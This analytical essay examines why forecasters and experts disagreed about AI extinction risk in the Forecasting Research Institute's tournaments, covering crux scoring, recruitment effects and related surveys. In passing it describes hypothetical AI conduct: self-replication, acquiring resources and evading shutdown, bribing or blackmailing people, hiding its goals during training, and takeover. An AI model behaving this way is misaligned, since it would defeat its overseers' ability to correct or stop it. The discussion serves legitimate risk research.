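After the XPT, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never understood the case for AI risk, while others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. To test this, FRI asked participants at the end of the follow-up study to give the three best arguments on each side.

The answers mostly matched. Both groups said the sceptical case rests on the claims that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the evidence for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably control a dangerous AI. Both said the case for concern rests on fast progress, commercial pressure on developers, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to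 acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

However, the sceptics gave two other arguments that barely featured in the concerned group's summaries. They thought 2100 was too soon for AI capable of killing everyone, and they saw little evidence that AI would have that goal. A few concerned participants touched on these points, but timing and AI's goals were two of the main subjects on which the groups disagreed.

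Rosenberg and colleagues call the results "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched, and people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them or got facts wrong. In a harder test, independent judges would try to tell real sceptics' explanations from those written by concerned participants imitating them.

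The study is strong evidence against the idea that superforecasters would become worried if they had time to learn the arguments. These sceptics had time and access to people who could explain the case well, but their median forecast stayed near 0.1%.

### How FRI scored the cruxes

If the groups disagreed mainly because they expected different things by 2030, they should agree much more once they imagine the same events happening. FRI and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. It also asked four questions meant to take about an hour each, some on the same subjects as the shorter ones.

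For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then worked out the risk if the event did not happen, since a consistent forecaster must satisfy

risk now = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it does not.

A crux scored well if learning the answer would, on average, change a person's forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. This is a fairly good crux for her, but learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

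The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) called this score the value of information and calculated it on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would count for more than it does in percentage points. The score is low for an event that someone thinks almost impossible, even if it would alarm them, and zero for a likely event that would not change their estimate of the risk. In an example from *adversarial collab*, an FRI page holding the study's data, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the risk at 3% and the chance of cyberattacks using AI, of a certain severity, at 15%. She would still put the risk at 3% after such attacks, so the question scores zero for her.

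The table gives the groups' medians for some of the more revealing questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
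| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Testers find that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
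| AI causes two disasters, the second far worse than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's view would not change if alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned group's other best questions were mostly about alignment and dangerous AI abilities, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technology and AI seeking power in the real world. Answers to one group's best questions would often not change the other group's views.

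Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, and some noted that the United States had grown that fast before. Government rules requiring tests of AI systems before release also made no difference to the median person in either group.

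These conditional forecasts are fragile. FRI asked about the two AI disasters twice. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% in their ten-minute forecasts, but 17% after about an hour's thought, below their starting estimate. FRI also dropped thirteen logically inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their views little, but some lowered their estimates during the study because of what governments were doing.

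### The question most likely to narrow the gap

A question can inform both sides without bringing their views closer, so FRI used a second score, the value of discrimination. It measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Counting two versions of the question, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

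Rosenberg and colleagues work through the longer version with the pair whose score was in the middle, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To find the average gap afterwards, FRI needed one probability of a "yes" for the pair. It converted their chances to odds (0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael) and took the geometric mean, √(0.176 × 0.460) ≈ 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

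0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points,

about one point less than the present gap. The published reduction is slightly larger, 1.2 points or 5.35%, apparently because FRI measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage to the 22.7 points.

That one point comes entirely from Blake's lower estimate of the chance of a "yes". At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because her estimate of the risk already allows for both answers. Averaging her odds with Blake's makes a "no" more likely than she thinks, and a "no" would lower her estimate of the risk. A crux like this can close a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about what will happen and the answer would greatly change at least one of their estimates.

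The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far any crux can be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their present estimate would then already have to be higher.

A "yes" would raise both Blake's and Yael's estimates, but Yael's by far more, so the gap between them would grow to 30 percentage points. The median sceptic would react much more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a "yes" only 1% likely.

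The question could resolve "yes" before the end of 2030, but it cannot resolve "no" until then. A "yes" requires testers to find all three abilities. Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. One sceptic thought a model might only barely pass, and that people would respond by strengthening safeguards. Some concerned participants would be reassured that testers had found the danger in time. The wording allows for such differences, because an AI could evade deactivation by renting servers from several companies or by breaking into guarded computing centres, and the second would be much more alarming.

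Answering some questions would probably widen the gap. The median pair would disagree by about 10% more after learning whether the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. The sceptic in that pair would ignore the answer. The concerned participant would become more worried if the researchers hadn't changed their minds, which both participants thought was the more likely result.

Different expectations about 2030 therefore explain only a little of the disagreement, at least when each question is considered separately. FRI didn't ask what people would think if several of these events happened together. If the METR question resolved "yes", AI wrote and released better AI without permission, and an AI disaster killed thousands, the sceptics might change their views much more than their separate answers suggest.

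### What they expected over a thousand years

The two groups gave very different estimates of AI risk even though they closely agreed on the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100. The median sceptic put that chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. In the XPT, too, later expected dates for AI had explained little of the gap in risk forecasts.

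FRI asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Some participants didn't think such a displacement would necessarily be bad.

The sceptics expected such a long delay because, even if AI could do 95% of cognitive work, the rest might include many important tasks that still needed people. They also thought that robots might develop more slowly than software, and that an AI would need physical abilities to control resources. Two sceptics FRI interviewed afterwards doubted that AI could learn enough from text alone, and said they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as people do. The sceptics also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would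 exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

Concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that far more capable systems would soon follow. They thought such systems could act without robots, by using computers or by bribing or blackmailing people.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Sceptics argued that few possible goals require killing everyone, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values. Concerned participants replied that AI could learn to imitate people in training without sharing their motives, then behave differently in new situations. They also thought somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that a safe system with strict limits on its actions might not be able to stop it.

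FRI then asked about a wider group of harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

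Subtracting the last row from 100% gives Rosenberg and colleagues' headline figures, a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The columns don't add to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group placed almost all the risk before 2100. The sceptics spread it over a longer period, though their figures still imply more risk per year before 2200 than afterwards.

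The agreement comes partly from including milder harms and partly from allowing more time. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its median for any of the listed harms by 2100 was less than five times theirs. In percentage points, however, including milder harms widened the gap from 20 to 27, and allowing more time then narrowed it to 10. These results don't show that the groups would agree about extinction over a thousand years. For this century, the concerned group put the chance that AI would deliberately kill everyone at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%.

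Sceptics who expect dangerous AI to take centuries to develop can reasonably ask for evidence of danger before accepting burdensome restrictions, because people would have time to see clear demonstrations and correct their mistakes. Concerned people who expect it within a few decades, and think it could act quickly, can reasonably ask developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, because the first convincing demonstration of danger may come too late.

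The sceptics took even the low risks they forecast seriously. One told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Participants agreed less about what rapid economic growth would mean. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would point to a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would point to a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that more dangerous AI was coming.

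### Different ways of judging evidence

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent, given how many large mammals had disappeared after humans reached their continents.

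The two groups also reasoned in opposite directions about long chains of events. Suppose extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance. The probability of all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose survival requires five independent safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding. All five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of disaster. The inputs are invented and neither set looks extreme, yet the results are close to the two groups' estimates.

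The risk estimate depends heavily on whether such steps are independent, which neither side can settle by multiplying the probabilities more carefully. An AI far more capable than people might make all five steps towards extinction likely at once, and a competent government might strengthen all five safeguards.

The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and gave more weight to how slowly societies usually adopt technology. They cited the Y2K bug, which caused great alarm but little damage, as a warning about such predictions. The concerned participants thought past cases were a poor guide to AI and were more willing to follow an argument to an unfamiliar conclusion. Both sides knew their methods had sometimes failed.

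Rosenberg and colleagues think these differences help explain why discussion achieved so little. The XPT's finding that worry about AI tended to go with worry about other dangers offers some support, as do the answers to the questions about people changing their minds. Participants probably meant that if people whose judgement they trusted became more or less worried, they would take this as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than simply copy them. They did not trust the other group's judgement enough to draw the same conclusion when its members changed their minds.

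FRI did not measure participants' worldviews separately from their opinions about AI. Its account relies mostly on what they wrote and said while debating AI, when those who were worried would naturally defend theoretical arguments and those who weren't would question them. Asking the same people to judge long theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects would be a better test.

The make-up of the groups also makes it hard to tell where these habits come from. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants were all domain experts, whom FRI had found largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. A preference for past cases over theory could come from forecasting experience, social circles, or the views on AI for which FRI selected the participants. Two sceptical domain experts are too few to separate these explanations, and the concerned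 group included no superforecasters from the XPT, although some XPT superforecasters, such as Peter McCluskey, were worried about AI.

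## How recruitment and community membership could produce the gap

In the XPT, as in the follow-up study, it is hard to separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of their communities. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that they had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup. If the EA movement attracts worried people, or makes people worried, the expert median may partly reflect whom FRI recruited. But superforecasters also have their own community, which could have lowered their estimates.

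### The experts FRI recruited and lost

Those percentages come to about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. Attendance is a crude measure of belonging, since some people go once out of curiosity while others read the movement's books for years and never attend.

In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called the experts a "convenience sample" of people who were willing to spend four months forecasting. They were closer to EA than other experts, and perhaps younger than people expect experts to be. FRI also took more specialists in AI than in climate because it had more questions about AI. FRI warns in an appendix to its report that the people who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields. Karger would have preferred to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people, much as AI Impacts does when it surveys people who have published computer science papers. Researchers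 could then have compared the sample with the population it came from, which they cannot do for the XPT's 80 experts because nobody can say what that population was.

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 111 people who finished were 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, a ratio of nearly two to one, according to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of FRI's 2023 report with the later journal article. The AI model Claude wrote the comparison for The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes reviews of research. Nobody appears to have checked it, but these counts match the dropout rates.

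The final median for AI extinction by 2100 includes forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts, and FRI kept dropouts' forecasts in the analyses where they were relevant. However, people who left early could no longer revise their forecasts. Karger said that the AI experts' median fell from 6% when they first answered to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the experts who stayed were responsible for most of the experts' decline, the dropouts' older forecasts may have kept the final expert median from falling further.

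Karger thinks dropout made it much harder to measure changes of mind but hardly affected the final numbers, because the people who left probably wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, though nobody can check this. He was also cautious about the fall, which may partly reflect news at the time about growing attention to AI safety.

Discussion within the teams can't have created the gap, because the experts' median was already 12 times the superforecasters' in the first forecasts, which participants made alone. Any influence from participants' wider communities had mostly happened before the tournament.

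### Four explanations and what they predict

People who fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers. A research field devoted to human extinction would then attract many worried people, even if studying the risk made nobody more worried. If this selection effect explains the gap, experts should have had high estimates before they entered the field, and further study should hardly have changed them. A random sample of all AI researchers should also give a lower median estimate than the XPT's experts did.

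FRI's call for volunteers was a second round of selection, and it could have worked in either direction. Karger suggested that the most worried specialists may have refused to spend 50 hours forecasting a disaster when they could be working to prevent it. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Adding three forecasts of zero to the 88 that FRI received would lower the superforecasters' median by only one or two places in the ranking. Such refusals would change the median much only if many other superforecasters had declined for the same reason without telling him.

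Karger was less concerned about selection among the experts because earlier surveys of experts had produced similar estimates. This is limited reassurance, since people also chose whether to answer those surveys, and experts who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader proposed that personality contributed to the gap. Superforecasters already enter tournaments in their spare time, but it is unusual for experts to spend months arguing with strangers about existential risk. Those who agree to do so may be especially open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting a third group, such as lecturers and doctoral students in unrelated subjects, who would be giving up just as much time. If that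 group also gave high estimates, the experts' knowledge would seem less important in explaining theirs. The experts' high dropout rate fits this account, but they could also have dropped out because they were busier.

Social influence is different because it changes people after they join. Their estimates should rise with membership, even if they never study the arguments closely, and should cluster around figures that respected members have published. Karger saw some of this deference during the tournament, when experts justified forecasts by citing Ord's book and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. But deference does not always raise estimates. One participant who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

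Alternatively, the experts may be more worried because they know more. If so, study should raise the estimates of people who begin as sceptics, and specialists should do better on questions in their field that can be checked. The evidence so far is mixed. The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI test results that later occurred, but the sceptics in the follow-up study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates.

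The superforecasters' habits could also produce a gap. They earned their title on questions about the next two years or so, where expecting little change is usually right. Suppose 100 questions ask about dramatic events, and only two happen. Under the Brier formula, someone who answers 2% every time has an average error score of 0.039, while someone who always answers 10% gets a worse score of 0.052. After years of this feedback, a forecaster learns to be cautious about dramatic claims.

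That lesson can mislead over longer periods. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any two years has a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, chance of happening at least once in eighty. Superforecasters can do this calculation, but nobody has a base rate for an AI catastrophe, so they may rely instead on a general sense that dramatic events are rare. If this explains the gap, superforecasters should give lower estimates than experts for all unprecedented dangers, agree with them where there is a long historical record, and underestimate progress in fast-changing technologies. The XPT results broadly fit these predictions, although the AI experts also underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters' caution helped them on hydrogen prices.

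Several of these causes may have acted on the same person. A student already anxious about technology might read Ord, join a discussion group, learn a great deal and then make friends who share her worry. We could not tell from her forecast at age 30 how much each of these contributed to it.

### How much EA attendance could explain

The attendance figures limit how much FRI's recruitment can explain. In a group of 100 experts, 42 of whom have attended an EA meetup, attendance would matter most if all 42 gave estimates above the group's median. The other 58 would then include all 50 experts below the median and eight above it, so the median would be at about the 86th percentile of their estimates. Removing the 42 attendees would lower the median to the middle of the remaining 58 estimates, with 29 people below it.

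In general, if a share *a* of a group attended, removing them can lower the median at most to the point that was originally at the

(1 − *a*) / 2

quantile. For the experts this is the 29th percentile, and for the superforecasters, with *a* at 9%, it is between the 45th and 46th. Removing the superforecasters who had attended would therefore hardly lower their median.

If 12 of the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction by 2100 had attended an effective altruism meetup (about the same share as for all experts), removing them could lower the median at most from the 15th-lowest forecast to the ninth-lowest. Even then, the gap with the superforecasters would disappear only if at least nine AI experts had answered at or below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. At least three did, because the five with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24%. FRI's headline figures don't show whether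 another six did.

The 42% also covers experts on every subject. About 34 experts had attended a meetup, and there were only 32 AI experts, so in principle all of the AI experts could have attended, or none. If 70% of them had, removing those people could lower the AI experts' median forecast to the 15th percentile of their original forecasts. If only 10% had, the median could fall no lower than the 45th percentile.

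Removing people from the sample shows what a different set of recruits might have produced, but the effect of social influence depends on what the same people would have believed if they had never encountered EA. In the most extreme case, the 12 attenders would still be in the sample but would all have put the risk near zero. The median of the 29 would then be the third-lowest forecast among the other 17 people, which is at most 0.24% and so below the superforecasters' median. Arithmetic alone therefore can't rule out that EA influence explains all of the gap or none of it.

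There appears to be no published breakdown of the XPT's forecasts by EA attendance. FRI released data and code with the journal article, according to *Deep Analysis*. If these include the survey answers on attendance, comparing the median forecasts of attenders and non-attenders should be easy. A higher median among attenders would fit selection, influence and knowledge equally well. Finding no difference would be more informative, because it would count against the idea that EA in particular produced the experts' high estimates.

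### Experts' estimates of nuclear war and disease

The gap is not confined to AI. In the discussion of its announcement, readers of the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups on nuclear extinction, and Astral Codex Ten gives figures for natural pandemics:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
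| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Major natural pandemic | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |

The ratio between the groups' estimates was almost as large for nuclear extinction as for extinction caused by AI. Their estimates were much closer for natural pandemics, for which they could consult centuries of records. A bias limited to people who work on AI cannot explain why nuclear specialists also gave estimates several times higher than the superforecasters'.

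The simplest version of the EA-influence explanation does not fit the nuclear figure either. Ord put the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe at 0.1% over about a century. If the experts had mostly repeated estimates from EA circles, their figure should have been near or below his, especially since extinction is a narrower outcome, but it was five and a half times as high. However, the XPT had only 12 nuclear experts, so a few unusual recruits could have made a large difference.

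The superforecasters' estimates better fit the explanation based on their own habits. They disagreed with Ord far more about new technologies than about nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Their estimate of 0.074% for nuclear extinction was close to his figure for nuclear war. But they put extinction from engineered diseases at 0.01%, while he had put the corresponding existential risk at about 3.3%, and their AI estimate was about a twenty-sixth of his. Some of the disagreement comes from his broader definition of existential catastrophe, which matters particularly for AI.

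Participants who gave higher risk estimates for one of AI, nuclear weapons and disease tended to give higher estimates for the others. This better fits a general disposition to expect disaster than a tendency among specialists to overrate the danger of whatever they study. With that tendency, an AI researcher would give a high estimate for AI but an ordinary one for nuclear war.

Combining the two groups can exaggerate this pattern. Suppose every expert answered 3% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, and every superforecaster answered 0.4% and 0.07%. The correlation across all participants would be perfect, even though answers would not vary within either group. To show a general disposition, researchers would need to find the correlation within each group.

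A correlation might also reflect consistent reasoning about how the risks are connected. Karger pointed out that someone who expects AI to advance quickly may think it will make engineered diseases and nuclear war more likely. Some participants may instead be too gloomy and others too cheerful, but he did not think the XPT data could distinguish such biases from a belief in connected risks. The reader who suggested personality tests expected worried participants to score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions.

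Karger has suggested that it might help to ask people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. AI had nothing to do with that danger, so if people who think humanity barely survived also give high estimates of AI risk, a general view of the world is probably influencing both answers.

None of this rules out selection through EA or similar communities. FRI contacted organisations that work on many existential risks, and these organisations may attract people who fear all of those risks. The results for nuclear war and disease are mainly evidence against the narrower idea that AI circles alone made the experts pessimistic.

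### Familiarity with AI safety and concern about it

A survey of AI researchers recruited separately from the XPT comes closer to testing whether knowledge makes people worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew ideas from AI safety. He also asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, including that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

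Respondents who knew more about the safety ideas tended to be more worried. One idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

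Many respondents to Field's survey knew little about AI safety. His detailed results show that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard the name. His summary instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That would support the knowledge explanation for the XPT's gap, but his results fit selection just as well. People who already fear AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the subject is silly will probably never learn its vocabulary. A survey that measures familiarity and concern at the same time cannot show which came first.

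Field recruited most of the AI safety researchers in his sample through the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study. They made up about 9% of respondents, and their average answers all look like whole numbers divided by seven, so there may have been only seven of them. They strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, this group alone would produce a correlation of around −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

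Field also measured whether people recognised technical names, which is not quite the same as understanding the ideas. About half of his respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, so some of them evidently accepted the idea without knowing the term. Recognising the term may be a better sign of contact with the AI safety community than of thought about the problem.

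Another part of the survey could, in principle, separate the effect of knowledge from that of selection. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: a summary of the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic account of near-term AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Because of this random assignment, prior worry could not explain a difference between the groups. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

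This is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the questions that followed it. A proper test would randomly assign more researchers to either a long course on AI safety or an equally demanding course on something else, and question them again a year later.

Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted took part, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Even so, his findings show that concern extends beyond safety researchers. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Neither answer gives a probability of extinction to compare with the XPT's 3%.

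### Reviewers' criticisms of the sample and statistics

The Unjournal published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 and a second evaluation three days later. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators questioned FRI's definition of an expert and asked whether it had properly considered bias from dropouts. They also thought that showing participants earlier forecasts might have anchored their answers, and that FRI's confidence intervals did not properly capture uncertainty. They objected to FRI's methods of combining forecasts and thought it had neither tested differences statistically nor measured how much forecasts depended on one another.

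The complaint about dependence matters here because members of a community may share information and opinions. Counting each of them as a separate source of evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. With equal-sized teams, a common approximation for the number of independent forecasts is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

where *n* is the number of people, *m* is the size of each team and *r* is the correlation between teammates' forecasts. With 88 superforecasters in teams of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 42, and a confidence interval should be about 45% wider than one that treats everybody as independent. (The correlation is an assumed figure.) The same reasoning applies to people who have never shared a team but have read the same books or used the same forecasting forum.

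The researchers had not published a written reply when The Unjournal summarised the evaluations, but Karger discussed several of the same criticisms in his September 2024 interview. He agreed that it was fair to ask who the experts were, and said that FRI had recruited them in a "somewhat ad hoc" way.

The journal article describes the selection of experts much as the 2023 report does and, according to the comparison, says less about dropouts. But it adds a discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions anonymously over several rounds. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and Karger and colleagues now say this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily when they haven't publicly committed to a view. They suggest keeping forecasts anonymous throughout a future tournament, which would also reduce the pressure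 on participants to agree with well-known members of their community. The journal's own reviewers may have prompted this addition, so it is not clearly a response to The Unjournal.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if every expert had learned to fear AI at EA meetups, that would not show that AI is safe. People can join a group for social reasons and pick up true beliefs there. A superforecaster who gives a low estimate out of habit may also be right. The journal article's suggestion that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed has the same limitation, because it concerns how they reasoned, not whether AI is dangerous.

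The origin of a belief affects how much an outsider should learn from someone holding it. Suppose that a panel recruited like the XPT's experts has a 90% chance of giving a high median if AI is very dangerous and an 80% chance if it is not, because worried people volunteer in either case. A high median then multiplies the odds that AI is very dangerous by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. If selection were so strong that the panel would give a high median whatever the truth, the multiplier would be 1 and an outsider would learn nothing from the result. The outsider should then return to the odds they held before hearing from the panel, but not go below them.

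The same calculation applies to superforecasters. If they would give a low estimate for almost any unprecedented danger, their low estimate for AI is weak evidence about AI in particular. An outsider who gives less weight to both groups' estimates for these reasons still has to judge the arguments, such as those about whether an AI system would resist being switched off and whether people could stop it.

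## Whether the gap appears in other groups and later panels

If contact with EA made the XPT's experts unusually worried, experts from a wider pool should give lower estimates, and skilled forecasters close to EA should give high ones. Among groups that have answered similar questions since 2022, skilled forecasters close to EA did give high estimates, but the results for wider pools of experts are mixed. Machine-learning researchers in general seem to be about as worried as the XPT's experts were, but a panel that FRI has surveyed since 2025 is less worried.

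### Skilled forecasters close to effective altruism

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose founders started out as a team on INFER, a public forecasting site. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, the group published a combined forecast from 11 members that put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety, 2022). In such a takeover, AI systems with goals that people did not intend would seize control from humans.

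The group had invited most of its members for their accuracy on public forecasting sites, and a few were also superforecasters. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in the EA movement, calls the group's record extremely good. Although the members were skilled generalists, their combined estimate was even higher than those of the XPT's AI experts. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

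Six of the 11 had been highly engaged in EA before they joined. Some members had come in through friends and acquaintances, which tilted the group further towards EA. Samotsvety therefore calculated separate figures for the other five:

| Question | All 11 members | The five not highly engaged in EA before joining |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
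| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |

The five were less worried than the whole group but slightly more confident that very capable AI would arrive this century. The published totals suggest that the six engaged members gave takeover an average probability of about 40%. In this group, earlier involvement in EA was associated more with believing that AI would be dangerous than with believing that it would arrive. The group is tiny, but the XPT showed something similar, since disagreement about when AI would arrive explained little of the gap in its risk estimates.

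Even the 14% comes from a group with ties to EA. Several members had become more involved in the movement since joining the group. Most had read or skimmed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power over people, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The founder who ran the survey had expected a lot of scepticism in those meetings, but almost everyone put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more.

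Skilled forecasters may become worried once they study the case for AI risk, but the sceptics in FRI's follow-up study did so and barely changed their estimates. Neither these sceptics nor Samotsvety's members can show how a typical superforecaster would respond, because FRI had picked the sceptics for their low estimates and Samotsvety's members had joined a group with an interest in AI.

The 25% is also a forecast on a different question from the XPT's. It includes takeovers that everybody survives, whereas FRI asked about extinction. Samotsvety's members assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI capable of a takeover, and they left out disasters in which people deliberately misused AI.

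The question about AGI by 2070 allows a closer comparison, because FRI used almost the same definition of AGI in the XPT's closing survey. Assuming AGI by then, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 and its AI experts gave 7%. Samotsvety gave 38%, but its forecast covered any existential catastrophe and had no deadline, which must account for some of the difference. That can't explain why the groups also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, while the XPT's superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070, a deadline nearly three decades later.

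Samotsvety's members shortened their timelines again in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, they then gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The typical superforecaster in the XPT had given advanced AI only a 5% chance by 2035, though ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. The definitions behind the Samotsvety, XPT and Metaculus forecasts differ in at least one important way, although 80,000 Hours treats them as the same. The Metaculus question requires robotic abilities, while FRI's four tests included an Atari game and no robotics.

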